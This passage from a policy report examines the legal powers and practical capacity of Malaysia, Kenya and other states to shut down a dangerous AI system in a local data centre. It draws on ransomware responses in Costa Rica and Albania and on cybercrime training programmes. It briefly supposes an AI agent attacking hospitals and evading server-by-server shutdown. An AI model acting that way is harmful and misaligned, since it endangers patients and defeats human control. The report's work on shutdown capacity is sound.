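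The criteria officials describe do not cover who the tenants are, what they run or how the operator would disconnect one of them. Johor could easily add these points, since the committee has already told developers to change their engineering. For example, it had Bridge and another company cool their servers with treated sewage water. It could also require a contact who answers at any hour and a tested way to cut off each tenant separately. The best time to ask is before approval, while the developer still needs the state's permission.

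Local councils can order building work to stop immediately. In November 2026, a council in the Pontian district of Johor did so at a development where construction waste from Singapore was allegedly used to reclaim land, according to The Star's *Stop-work order issued on Pontian project over five council violations, foreign waste* (2026). The project was not reported to be a data centre, and a power to stop construction may not extend to the servers in a finished building.

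### What the Cyber Security Act allows

The obvious statute for an emergency is the Government of Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024), in force since 26 August 2024. It gives broad powers to the head of the National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) and to officers authorised by a minister, but no section expressly lets anyone order a data centre or one of its tenants switched off.

| Section | Power | Main limit |
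|---|---|---|
| 14 | Order anyone to hand over relevant information, such as a tenant's name | Covers information only |
| 35 | After investigating an incident, tell the owner of a critical system how to respond | Applies only to officially designated owners |
| 39 | Search premises with a warrant, and seize or seal equipment | There must be reason to suspect an offence under the Act |
| 40 | Do the same without a warrant | Waiting would harm the investigation or the evidence |
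| 46 | Obtain passwords and decryption codes | Applies during a search |

Section 35 comes closest to a shutdown power. The agency's head may direct the owner of a critical system to take the measures "necessary to respond to or recover from" an incident, which could presumably include disconnecting a machine. Anyone who disobeys faces a fine of up to 200,000 ringgit (about $49,000), up to three years in prison, or both. But the Act is meant to protect important Malaysian systems from attack. If an AI agent in Johor attacked a Malaysian hospital, the directive would go to the hospital, because it owns the system under attack. If the hospital were in another country, section 35 might not apply.

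A directive could apply to the data centre if the authorities had already designated its owner. They could designate the owner only if disrupting the data centre's computers would harm a service essential to Malaysia. A data centre that hosts government records or processes a bank's payments would probably meet this test, but one used to train models for a foreign company might not. The agency's head may also issue directives on national cyber security to "any other person", but the Act sets no specific penalty for ignoring one.

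Sealing is more practical. If equipment is too large to remove, officers must seal it where it stands. Abkhaz miners ignored such seals, but in Malaysia breaking one is punishable by up to two years in prison. A sealed server keeps running, however, unless somebody also cuts its power. Officers also need to suspect an offence under this Act, and most of its offences are failures to report, assess risks or obtain a licence. Hacking is a crime under other laws, so investigators might have to rely on those instead.

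The statute sets no deadline for a directive under section 35, which can only follow an investigation. But designated owners must report an incident within six hours, according to a notice from MAICSA, a professional body for company secretaries. They must also assess their risks every year and have an audit at least every two years, according to DFDL's *Updates to the Cyber Security Act 2024*. The agency can hold exercises with them and could use one to rehearse disconnecting a tenant.

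The Act allows appeals only to the minister, and only over licences for companies that sell security services. An operator that objected to a directive would presumably have to ask a court to review it. The Act protects officials from lawsuits unless they acted in bad faith and without reasonable cause. It also prevents a tenant from suing an operator merely for giving information under section 14, but it has no similar clause for an operator that disconnects a tenant on official orders.

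Another provision could slow cooperation with foreign governments. Officials may disclose what they learn only for the purposes of the Act, for court proceedings, or with the permission of a national committee chaired by the prime minister. The committee could authorise them in advance to share warnings and technical details with a state under attack.

Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 contains a broader emergency power. In a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, the king or a minister he authorises may suspend a communications licence or take temporary possession of a licensee's network facilities. Data-centre and cloud companies have had to register under the Act since 2022, so it probably gives the government some power over them. A court would have to decide whether "network facilities" include a tenant's AI servers.

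### Orders that Malaysia has carried out

Malaysia has more practice in blocking services and cutting off electricity thieves than in closing data centres. In January 2026 its communications regulator restricted access to Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. The regulator lifted the restriction later that month. It had acted quickly, but its order only kept people in Malaysia from using Grok and did not stop the machines that ran it.

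Malaysia's campaign against illegal cryptocurrency mining is closer to a physical shutdown. In November 2025 the energy ministry told parliament that the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises where miners were stealing power between 2020 and August 2025, or roughly 200 a month. The theft cost about 4.6 billion ringgit. Malaysia can evidently detect unusual electricity use and send inspectors to the site, but the number of premises suggests that miners kept opening new sites about as fast as inspectors found the old ones.

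Tenaga could easily find a licensed data centre, which draws a known load, but it could not use the law on stolen electricity against a paying customer. Once it had a lawful order from someone else, the company could cut the supply within minutes. The site's generators would have to be dealt with separately.

On this evidence, Malaysia is not an unable state, because it has functioning police, an experienced electricity company and officials who refuse powerful investors. However, nobody has clear legal authority to order a single AI tenant disconnected, and it is uncertain whether the government has enough people who could supervise a disconnection.

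### Kenya's small data centres and large plans

Kenya's data centres are much smaller than Johor's. The commercial sites around Nairobi have mostly offered a few megawatts each. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that was to start at 100 megawatts and might eventually reach 1,000. Kenya's peak electricity demand was around 2,300 megawatts in early 2025, and the full site would have used more than 40% of that amount. No government could overlook a site that large, but it might hesitate to shut down such a big electricity customer.

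Schwab and colleagues count Kenya among the countries drafting the most demanding duties for companies that provide AI models. Kenya's 2026 AI bill would require providers to assess serious risks, and a regulator would accredit AI auditors, but parliament had not passed the bill by 30 July 2026, when their mapping closed. Kenya also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents in its 2025 national AI strategy, but the channel was not yet operating. Kenya therefore had some provision in all four areas the mapping covers, but no binding law in any of them.

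Kenya has no AI law, but other laws give it some relevant powers. Under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, police can ask a court for a warrant to enter premises and seize computer data for a criminal investigation. An amendment signed in October 2025 also lets a national committee order a website or application to be blocked if it promotes certain kinds of unlawful activity, such as terrorism. Like Malaysia's restriction on Grok, such an order prevents people from reaching a service but leaves its servers running. The Communications Authority, which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, hosts the national incident-response team. The team collects reports, issues warnings and coordinates the response, so it could learn of a dangerous system but would need someone else to shut it down.

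The best evidence of how fast Kenya can shut down communications equipment comes from broadcasting. On 25 June 2025, during anti-government protests, the Communications Authority told television and radio stations to end live coverage. When some continued, it had their transmitters switched off within hours. The High Court suspended the order the same day.

The same could happen to an AI shutdown order. This episode shows that fast courts are needed to protect against abuse, but a judge with a few hours to decide would have to rely on whatever technical evidence the government could produce. If that evidence came from a foreign intelligence service that did not want it shown in court, the government could lose a case it deserved to win.

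Kenya was also the target of a large attack in July 2023, when a flood of traffic disrupted eCitizen, the website for thousands of government services, for several days. Travellers had difficulty getting visas, and mobile payments were also affected. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. The government confirmed the attack and said that no data had been lost. American authorities seized the group's attack tool in March 2024 and later charged two Sudanese brothers. The attack is some evidence about Kenya's defences but hardly any about its ability to close a server hall in Nairobi, because Kenya had to keep its own website running and the attack tool was outside its control.

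### What twenty sets of AI rules leave out

Kenya's position is common among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which do not include Malaysia. Most provisions in these jurisdictions are not binding, and governments have mostly chosen to study advanced models before regulating them. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The British, Canadian and Japanese institutes can test a model and report a danger, but they rely on the company or another part of government to respond.

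The rules contain little about switching anything off. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, four concern whether people can stop or override a system. Three of these are in an assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, and the fourth is in non-binding Indian guidelines. The rules are also weak on detecting breaches. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 56 per cent do not mention how anyone would notice a breach.

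These figures probably understate what governments can do. The mapping leaves out defence and national security law, where a government might keep its emergency powers. Voluntary guidance can also have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In such a country, an official without statutory power might still get a data centre closed by telephoning the company.

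In another respect, the figures may be too generous, because the mapping records the powers a body has on paper but not its staff, budget or technical skill. A regulator with a binding power and two engineers would score higher than one with fifty engineers and only an advisory role, although the second might do more in an emergency. Training programmes are meant to address this kind of weakness, which a new statute cannot fix.

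### How the operator's home state can reach the machines

A weak regulator may be dealing with a company whose home government is stronger. A data centre in Johor is subject to Malaysian law under the territoriality principle, but the nationality principle also allows a state to regulate its own companies when they act abroad. The United States could therefore order an American cloud company to disconnect a customer in Malaysia, if American law gave an agency that power. The company could carry out the order from its headquarters, without any American official entering Malaysia or touching a computer there.

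Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often this might work, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, with 5 per cent of the value, which the researchers consider an underestimate because little information is public.

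The data have several weaknesses for this purpose. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of Johor's growth. Investment is only a rough measure of computing power. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, and a government facing an emergency might have the same trouble. They also counted both companies that ran a building and companies that provided cloud services in it as operators. In a shutdown, a company running the building can cut electricity to a rack, while a cloud provider can isolate a customer's software.

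Nationality is not always clear either. ZDATA, NTT and Bridge can be traced to three different countries, Bridge only through its investor. A foreign group usually runs a site through a local subsidiary, which is a company under Malaysian law, so the home state has to put pressure on the parent. A Chinese customer may also rent machines that an American cloud company keeps in a Japanese-run building. In that case Washington could probably get the customer disconnected faster than Beijing or Tokyo could, because the cloud company controls the machines.

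A regulator that is willing to act but too weak to do so alone could seek help from the operator's home state. If Kenya received a warning about a tenant in an American-run data centre, its officials could send the address and the evidence to the American authorities, who could order the parent company to identify the tenant, isolate its machines and preserve the records. Kenya would not need its own specialists, and the data centre's other tenants would stay online. Richardson and colleagues build on earlier proposals to have operators keep records, enforce rules and help check what AI companies claim about their computing.

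Existing law does not guarantee such help. The United States and China can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad, but those powers do not cover ordering a shutdown. The home government also has to be willing to help. If the tenant were its own military or one of its leading AI developers, the government might dispute the evidence or tell the company to keep the system running.

A data-centre operator's home state can also displace the local regulator. It might shut down a service that Malaysian hospitals depend on without asking Malaysia first. A company that received conflicting orders would probably obey the government that could harm it more, which for most large cloud companies is their home government. And a regulator that always relied on the United States would have little reason to train its own staff, so it would be unable to act if the operator were Chinese or the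 United States refused to help.

American analysts worry instead that host governments could have too much power over AI data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that these governments may lawfully compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and could gain leverage over the United States if important AI systems depended on sites abroad. By that reasoning, a Malaysian power to shut down an American developer's machines is a security risk, and the US government might ask for limits on it before allowing its companies to build there.

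The host state has one advantage, which is that its police can reach the building, the power line and the local staff. If the home state refuses to help, Malaysia or Kenya can still cut the electricity and stop the generators, though this would also disconnect everyone else in the building. Neither could force a company to keep a service running from abroad if the home state ordered it to stop.

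## Costa Rica and Albania: foreign cyber teams invited in during an attack

A government may be able to reach a data centre but have nobody who can isolate one tenant's machines. It can then invite specialists from abroad, as Costa Rica and Albania did in 2022 after hackers disabled parts of their governments. Both countries had recognised governments and controlled their territory, so they mainly lacked skill and staff.

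| | Costa Rica | Albania |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get in | About 11 April 2022 | May 2021 |
| Damage becomes visible | 18 April 2022 | 15 July 2022 |
| Outside help | The United States, Spain, Israel and companies, from spring 2022 | Companies from July 2022, an American military team from the autumn |
| Next large attack | 31 May 2022, by another group | September 2022, by the same attackers |
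| Recovery | Tax and customs platforms return in June 2022 | Prime minister reports full recovery on 7 September 2022 |

### Two ransomware gangs in Costa Rica

Conti, a gang based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's Finance Ministry with ransomware on 18 April 2022. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker offers to sell the key. MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack* reports that the Treasury lost its network and had to work by hand. CS Hub gives 12 April as the start. That is probably too early for the visible damage, but it is close to the date of the first intrusion, which the security company AdvIntel traced to 11 April.

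Costa Rica's outgoing president refused to pay a reported $10 million ransom, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). Conti had copied 672 gigabytes of government data and allegedly published 97 per cent of it, according to IAPP's *Ransomware attacks lead to national emergency in Costa Rica*. *2022 Costa Rican ransomware attack*, an encyclopedia article copied on Internet-in-a-Box, gives a rough estimate of $30 million a day for the losses to Costa Rican business. If that is even nearly right, refusing cost far more than paying would have, though paying would not have guaranteed a working decryption key.

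Conti tried to break into other government bodies almost every day until 2 May, according to a timeline by Jorge Mora, an official who helped lead the response. Mora said that software and "indicators of compromise" from the United States, Spain and private companies "blocked Conti a lot", Q Costa Rica reports. These indicators are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders can use to recognise an attacker. Mora had worked with the helpers, so he may have overstated how much they helped. Some break-ins still succeeded, and by 16 May the government had counted 27 affected institutions.

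Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks* explains that this allowed him to hire outside security experts without waiting for the legislature's permission. Foreign governments were already helping by then, so the decree probably mattered more for hiring contractors.

CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* lists Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain as the sources of technical help. Spain supplied microCLAUDIA, a program that blocks known ransomware. *Costa Rica Under Cyberattack by Russian Conti Gang*, in the US military's Southern Command magazine Diálogo Américas, describes weekly indicators from the three governments and training for public agencies. Much of this could be sent over the internet, without foreign engineers working on Costa Rican machines.

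The foreign help did not stop another gang, Hive, from attacking the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals, on 31 May. Staff shut down the digital medical records and went back to paper, and the systems returned in stages over the following months. European and American authorities effectively shut Hive down in January 2023, as CCDCOE notes, but the hospitals had already had to recover without their help.

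Ransomware struck Costa Rica's transport ministry in January 2023, and in March the United States announced $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences. When ransomware struck the state oil company, RECOPE, in November 2024, American specialists helped again. The second request could mean that Costa Rica still depended on foreigners, or only that it had learned whom to ask for help. Even rich countries call in outside firms after a serious attack.

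### Fourteen months inside Albania's networks

The attackers in Albania had much longer to prepare. They entered a government network in May 2021 through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to Microsoft (2022). The flaw had been public since 2019, but nobody had installed the fix. The intruders copied officials' email for months before anyone noticed.

The attackers in Albania began encrypting files on 15 July 2022. *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint report by the American federal police (FBI) and cybersecurity agency (CISA), says that when defenders started to respond, the attackers switched to a program that wiped whole disks and spent about eight hours moving from machine to machine. Engineers who tried to shut down an AI agent one server at a time could face the same difficulty if the agent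 noticed and could still reach the other servers.

Albania's government suspended its websites and called in Microsoft, whose response team led the investigation. CS Hub (2022) reports that the national information agency, AKSHI, also worked with Jones Group International, an American company. On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama said that all systems were working again and the attackers had not irreversibly destroyed any data. He had an interest in saying so, and the attackers had in any case already leaked stolen documents through social media.

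Microsoft, the FBI and CISA attributed the attack to Iran. Microsoft's evidence included that the attackers operated from Iran and that their wiping software had the same licence key as a program Iranian state hackers had used in 2019. The motive was probably Albania's sheltering of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Iran called the accusation baseless.

Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran on the day of Rama's statement. Within days, a second attack forced officials to take the border-control system offline, and on 10 September Albania blamed Iran for that attack too, according to SOCRadar. The United States then sent a military team, two months after the first attack.

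In November 2022, Albanian prosecutors asked a court to place five government IT officials under house arrest for failing to check and update the systems. The foreign teams' help did not prevent further attacks. The group that had claimed responsibility for the 2022 operation attacked Albania's parliament and a telephone company in December 2023, and the national statistics institute a few weeks later.

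### The terms of a "hunt forward" mission

The team came from the Cyber National Mission Force, part of US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks. The force calls such visits "hunt forward" operations because its specialists look for intruders in a partner's networks before they reach American ones. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes how the Albanian mission worked.

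- *Invitation.* The host government has to ask, which also supplies the consent that makes the visit lawful.
- *Networks.* The Americans searched only networks that Albania had chosen and given them access to.
- *Command.* The visitors sat beside Albanian staff. They remained under American command, but Albania decided where they could look.
- *Action.* The team reported intruders and weaknesses to the Albanians, who had to deal with them. Hunt forward teams do not remove threats themselves.
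- *Data.* Albania received the technical findings, and the Americans could take what they had learned home with its permission.
- *Departure.* The mission lasted three months. The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023) reports that about two dozen people took part and returned before the end of 2022.

Almost all of this comes from Cyber Command, which declined to tell The Record how many networks the team had examined. The United States has often been vague about these missions at the hosts' request. According to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command launched 22 overseas 'hunt forward' missions in 2023*, hosts worry that disclosing American help would show adversaries where they are weak. The secrecy is sensible, but it also stops a host's parliament and press from checking whether the American team kept to the terms.

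Some of the terms for hosting a foreign team in Albania were probably in place before the attack. Albania belongs to NATO, whose 1951 agreement on visiting forces covers matters such as which country may try a soldier accused of a crime. A host outside the alliance might have to settle such questions during the emergency.

### What the visitors gain

By March 2023, the force had carried out 44 missions on nearly 70 networks in 22 countries. DefenseScoop's *Cyber forces wrap up deployment to Albania in response to Iranian cyberattacks* (2023) reports that officials argue the missions benefit both sides, because the United States gets early warning of its adversaries' methods. In 2023 the missions led to the publication of more than 90 malware samples, which also helped defenders in other countries.

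*Uncle Sam reveals it sent cyber-soldiers to Albania* (Vumetric, 2023) reports a more troubling advantage for Cyber Command, which gets to put sensors on the hosts' networks. The officer who commands it has also headed the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, so a host has reason to ask what else the sensors might record and whether the team removes all of them when it leaves. Limiting the team to chosen networks reduces the risk, but a government that needs foreign experts to find Iranian intruders would struggle to tell whether the experts had left something behind.

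General Paul Nakasone, who then held both posts, told senators the missions build "tremendous confidence between nations". AKSHI's director said the cooperation had made her agency "feel safe". Such statements show that host officials were content at the time, though officials who had just received help were unlikely to criticise it in the helper's press release.

Repeated missions can be a sign of dependence. U.S. Cyber Command's *Building Resilience* (2023) reports that the command returned to Lithuania for a second operation that ended in 2023, little more than a year after the first. Lithuania has capable defenders of its own, so the return looks more like cooperation between allies. Repeated missions would be more worrying in a country with few specialists, because a host that relies on one helper loses its defence if relations with that helper worsen.

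Accepting help can also draw a government closer to the helper's political positions. The attack on Albania raised the question of whether it would ask NATO to treat the incident as an attack on the whole alliance. In August 2023, five months after the $25 million grant, Costa Rica decided to bar 5G equipment suppliers based in countries that had not joined the main treaty on cybercrime. This excluded Huawei, the Chinese company that Washington had long wanted its partners to avoid. Costa Rica cited security, a plausible concern after the 2022 attacks, and the timing alone does not show that the aid influenced the decision.

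### The EU's reserve of private responders

The European Union has since created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a standing arrangement in which private firms, rather than soldiers, commit in advance to help governments respond to and recover from large attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, hires the firms and assesses requests from member states, according to its page *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. It also checks who owns each firm, to make sure that states or people outside the EU and certain eligible countries do not control it. This partly addresses the worry that foreign teams might spy on their hosts, although a vetted European company would still see sensitive data.

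The European Commission agreed in August 2025 to contribute €36 million to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, according to *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (European Commission, 2025). This is a modest sum for an arrangement that serves the whole EU and some of its neighbours. If emergencies don't use up the contracted hours, governments can use the rest for preparation, such as testing their defences. A reserve for AI emergencies could likewise use its spare hours to rehearse shutdowns.

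States outside the EU can qualify for the Reserve only if they are associated with the EU's Digital Europe funding programme and meet further conditions. Ukraine gained access on 15 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The Commission says Moldova was included in 2024, but the American think tank FDD (2026) says it joined in 2025, before its parliamentary election. The later date fits better because the law that created the Reserve came into force only in February 2025. Kenya, Malaysia and Costa Rica are not eligible.

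In June 2026 officials practised calling on the Reserve during Cyber Europe, a large exercise about attacks on railways and ports. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) says this was the exercise's first such test and that players followed a written procedure for activating help. An exercise can show whether officials know the procedure, but it is a poor test of whether enough skilled people would be free if several countries asked at once.

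### The UN's list of people to call

A government without an ally or a place in the Reserve may not know whom to contact. The United Nations opened a directory of national contacts on 9 May 2024, by which time 92 of its 193 members had named theirs. During the negotiations, some states feared that others would use the directory to interfere in their affairs, so participation is voluntary (Dominioni 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). The UN tested the directory in June 2024 by emailing each contact and asking for a reply within 24 hours, and held a first simulation exercise in March 2025.

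A day is a reasonable target for a diplomatic inquiry but slow if an AI system is attacking hospitals. States have also not agreed on a standard form for messages, so a host state's official might receive a warning without the server's address or the evidence needed for a court order.

Small states have the more basic problem of having few officials to handle requests. At a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Vanuatu said that it also belongs to a separate cybercrime network and several regional ones, and that the same few officials often answer for all of them. Australia warned against overwhelming such contacts with requests. Argentina added that passing connection tests is not enough if states do not trust the directory during an incident.

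Tonga told the meeting that it received help quickly when its health system was attacked in 2025. It credited the relationships it had built with partners over a decade of regional cooperation, not the directory. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the EU considers the directory most useful where governments have no other channel. NAIIS, a Russian association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia wants to improve the directory and has proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to train developing countries.

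The directory lists only governments. Dominioni reports that China and the United States were among the states wary of giving private firms a formal role in these arrangements, including contact points of their own. A state with a dangerous AI system running on its territory would have to find an after-hours number for the operator elsewhere.

### When the machines belong to someone else

In both countries, the foreign helpers defended the government's own networks. Albania could give them passwords because its agencies ran the systems, and nobody with a right to object wanted the intruders to stay. A government that wants to shut down an AI company's servers may face an owner who refuses entry, withholds passwords and goes to court. Inviting a foreign team gives it no power over the company, so the government would still need its own lawful order.

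The division of labour in Albania could still be useful. Foreign specialists could work beside local officers in a data hall, identify the tenant's racks, and tell the officers which cables to pull. The officers would carry out the order under their own law. This requires local staff who can follow technical advice quickly. A government without them would have to let the foreign specialists act themselves, which goes beyond what the Americans did in Albania.

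Deciding who keeps the data would also be harder. The Americans mostly wanted to take home knowledge about Iranian hackers from Albania, which Albania had every reason to share. But the weights of an advanced AI model could be worth billions of dollars, and the assisting state might have companies that compete with the model's owner. The host would therefore have good reason to use its letter of consent to forbid copying, and to have its own officers keep any disks.

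## Cybercrime training and legal reform: what the programmes measurably changed

Capacity-building is outside help meant to give a state lasting laws, skills, staff or equipment, unlike the American team's three months in Albania. Donors have funded cybercrime programmes of this kind for more than a decade, and they are probably the closest model for preparing a weak regulator to close a server hall. The programmes have helped to change many laws, but there is much less evidence that they have helped states act faster or more effectively.

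One of the largest programmes is GLACY, a series of projects that the European Union and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, have run since 2013. GLACY helps countries outside Europe join and apply the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. The second project, GLACY+, had a budget of about €18.9 million, according to *Global Action on Cybercrime Extended* in the Cybil Portal, an online library of such projects. By the end of 2023, GLACY+ had carried out more than 1,000 activities and reached 129 countries, including 20 priority countries, according to the Council of Europe's *Closing Conference of the GLACY+ project*.

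Parts of the treaty would be useful in an AI emergency. Each party must give its authorities the power to search and seize computers, to make data on them inaccessible, and to require people who understand a system to explain it. Each must also keep a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour. These powers are meant for criminal investigations, so they would apply more easily to an AI agent that a gang runs on rented servers than to a malfunctioning system whose owner had broken no law.

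### Ghana from accession to arrests

Ghana had a national incident-response team from 2014, but it had few staff and few people reported incidents to it. *Ghana*, a World Bank case study (Collett and de Salins, 2023), describes a series of reforms that the president began in 2017. A new cybersecurity secretariat started that year with three employees.

Ghana's steps to join the Convention included a review of its laws, entry into GLACY+, cabinet approval and a vote in parliament in October 2018, according to Yankson's *Cyber Security Development*. The Convention took effect for Ghana in April 2019. In 2020 parliament passed a Cybersecurity Act that turned the secretariat's successor into the Cyber Security Authority and gave it a secure budget and the power to regulate. By 2023 the authority had more than 100 staff.

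The authority gives its own account of the training in the Council of Europe's *Co-operation with Ghana on Cybercrime*. By 2024 about 672 officials, including about 120 judges, had taken courses. Some of them now train colleagues, and the subject is compulsory for trainee judges. GLACY+ also trained the unit that runs Ghana's 24-hour contact point to handle foreign requests promptly and preserve evidence. In June 2023 Ghana signed the treaty's Second Additional Protocol, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ghana signed Council of Europe's Second Additional Protocol*. The protocol is meant to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence, especially when a life is at risk, but signing it did not yet bind Ghana.

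Ghana's Cyber Security Authority and police carried out four intelligence-led operations between May and July 2025, according to the Information Services Department's *CSA and Ghana Police Intensify Efforts Against Cybercrime*. GhanaWeb's *Cybercrime Clampdown* (2025) reports that the communications minister said in July that there had been multiple arrests and successful prosecutions over five months.

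Those prosecutions are hard to connect to the courses. The authority's account of GLACY+ gives the number of people trained, but not how many foreign requests they answered, how long the answers took, or how many defendants the courts convicted. A minister cited "multiple arrests", but there is no earlier figure to show whether arrests increased.

Crime figures are also weak evidence of what the programmes changed. According to Class FM's *Cybercrime*, reported cases rose from 1,317 in the first half of 2024 to 2,008 in the first half of 2025, and losses rose by 17 per cent to 14.94 million cedis. Crime may have increased, or more victims may have known where to report it, which was one of the aims of the reforms. Academic City University's *Academic City and partners issue white paper calling for stronger digital accountability* (2026) reports losses of over 19.3 million cedis for all of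 2025. If both figures count the same thing, losses in the second half of the year were less than a third of those in the first. A few large frauds could cause a swing of that size, which would hide any effect of training.

### What the evaluators counted

The Council of Europe (2023) published an evaluation of its cybercrime work from 2018 to 2021, covering nine projects with a total budget of €50.6 million. Its internal oversight office hired Bridges Consulting to carry it out. The evaluators also examined the organisation's work on human trafficking. Across both subjects, they interviewed 135 people, received 292 answers to four surveys and visited four countries, but not Ghana. A group of the organisation's managers commented on the draft.

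The evaluators counted 28 "intermediate outcomes" of the cybercrime work, their term for changes in a country's policies, laws or practices. Of these, 23 were changes in law, four in policy and one in practice. These counts support a narrower claim than the evaluators' finding of "unequivocal evidence" that the work had been highly successful.

The official targets were even weaker. Several counted activities, such as holding 40 activities to support better legislation, and an office can meet such a target without anything changing in the countries it helps. The evaluators criticised this and recommended measuring outcomes, but they also cited 22.8 million Microsoft Bing search results as a sign of the treaty's influence on political debate.

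The evaluation used Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions accompany a result, and had no control group. The evaluators recorded whether each of 41 countries had changed its law and tested ten conditions that might explain the outcome, such as media pressure or help from the Council of Europe. The Council's help was relevant but not sufficient. It was most often effective where the media were paying attention and the government had already made cybercrime part of national policy. Some countries changed their laws without any help, under pressure from several other sources.

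This method is sensible when there are too few countries for ordinary statistics, but 37 of the 41 countries had changed their laws, which left only four failures to compare with the successes. All 41 were parties to the treaty or observers, and the information about legal change came largely from officials and others involved in the work.

Cybil Portal's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013-2024* (2024) summarises a Council of Europe survey, which found that about 95 per cent of UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so. A new law in a GLACY country is therefore weak evidence that GLACY caused it, though GLACY reached so many countries that it may have contributed to the worldwide trend. The survey also found that many reforms were incomplete and left gaps in the powers to secure electronic evidence, which an investigator dealing with a data-centre operator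 would need more than a new definition of hacking.

Police cannot use a law until it is passed, so legal changes should appear before changes in practice. Six of the nine projects were still running at the time of the evaluation, and the pandemic had disrupted about half of the period it covered. Some changes in practice had probably not happened yet or had not been reported.

In the human trafficking work, independent experts visit each country, publish a report and later ask the government what it has done. The evaluators counted 160 changes there, 76 of them changes in practice. The cybercrime committee, by contrast, had suspended its assessments for about four years while it wrote the new protocol. The counts for the two fields come from different kinds of records, so they are not strictly comparable. But regular inspection probably makes governments change what they do, or at least makes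 the changes visible.

*Global Cybercrime* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the State Department had never comprehensively evaluated the US government's efforts to help other countries fight cybercrime. Until it did, the auditors wrote, the overall impact of those efforts would "likely remain unknown".

In an evaluation completed in June 2025, the department found significant progress on three of four goals, including new laws and membership of treaties and information-sharing networks. On the fourth, enforcement, it found more arrests, seizures, prosecutions and convictions in a few priority countries. This is the best sign in any of these evaluations that aid can change what police and courts do. However, the department was judging its own programme, and GAO's summary mentions no comparison with countries that received no help. Donors may also choose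 priority countries because their governments are already keen to act.

### A maturity score and a ranking

The University of Oxford's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model is meant to measure a country's preparedness. Reviewers meet officials, companies, universities and others, then rate the country on many subjects across policy, public awareness, education, law and technical standards. Each rating is one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". Ghana's government commissioned a review, completed in 2018, and used it to plan its reforms.

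Repeating the review some years later shows which of a country's stages have changed, but not why. The Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States published two rounds for Latin America and the Caribbean, in 2016 and 2020. A country can rise a stage by adopting a strategy or setting up a response team, even if the team has never disconnected anything. Comparing rounds can mislead if different people attended the meetings or the questions changed in between.

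The World Bank's Cybersecurity Multi-Donor Trust Fund, which pools money from several governments, pays for assessments, studies and advice of this kind. It paid for Collett and de Salins's study, which they wrote in close cooperation with Ghana's Cyber Security Authority. The cooperation gave them good access, but these ties make the study a poor substitute for an independent evaluation of the fund or of Ghana. The Bank's lending is on a different scale, with three digital projects in Ghana since 2006 totalling $498 million, about $20 million of it for cybersecurity.

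The programmes' main measure of success is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Ghana rose from 86th place in 2017 to 43rd in 2021, and in September 2024 its Cyber Security Authority announced in a press release that the country had reached the index's top tier. The ITU relies largely on questionnaires that governments fill in about themselves, though it also asks for supporting documents, which would make it hard to invent a statute. But the index measures commitment in the form of laws, institutions and agreements, so a country can score well even if its institutions are slow.

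In 2022, a year after Ghana reached 43rd place, a ransomware attack on its electricity sector left some customers without power for up to a week. Collett and de Salins say that the authority coordinated an immediate response and that the damage would have been significantly worse before the reforms. That is plausible, since Ghana had almost nobody to coordinate a response in 2017. But they don't measure an earlier response for comparison, and a week would be a very long time to wait for a dangerous AI system to go offline.

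### Operation Synergia III

INTERPOL runs joint operations that come closer to a shutdown. It collects lists of suspicious internet addresses, partly from security companies, and passes them to national police, who take the machines offline or have someone else do it. The third Synergia operation ran from 18 July 2025 to 31 January 2026 in 72 countries and territories. INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026) reports more than 45,000 addresses and servers taken down and 94 people arrested, with another 110 still under investigation.

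This division of labour helps a government with a weak regulator, because police who could never have traced a server themselves can still act once they are given its address.

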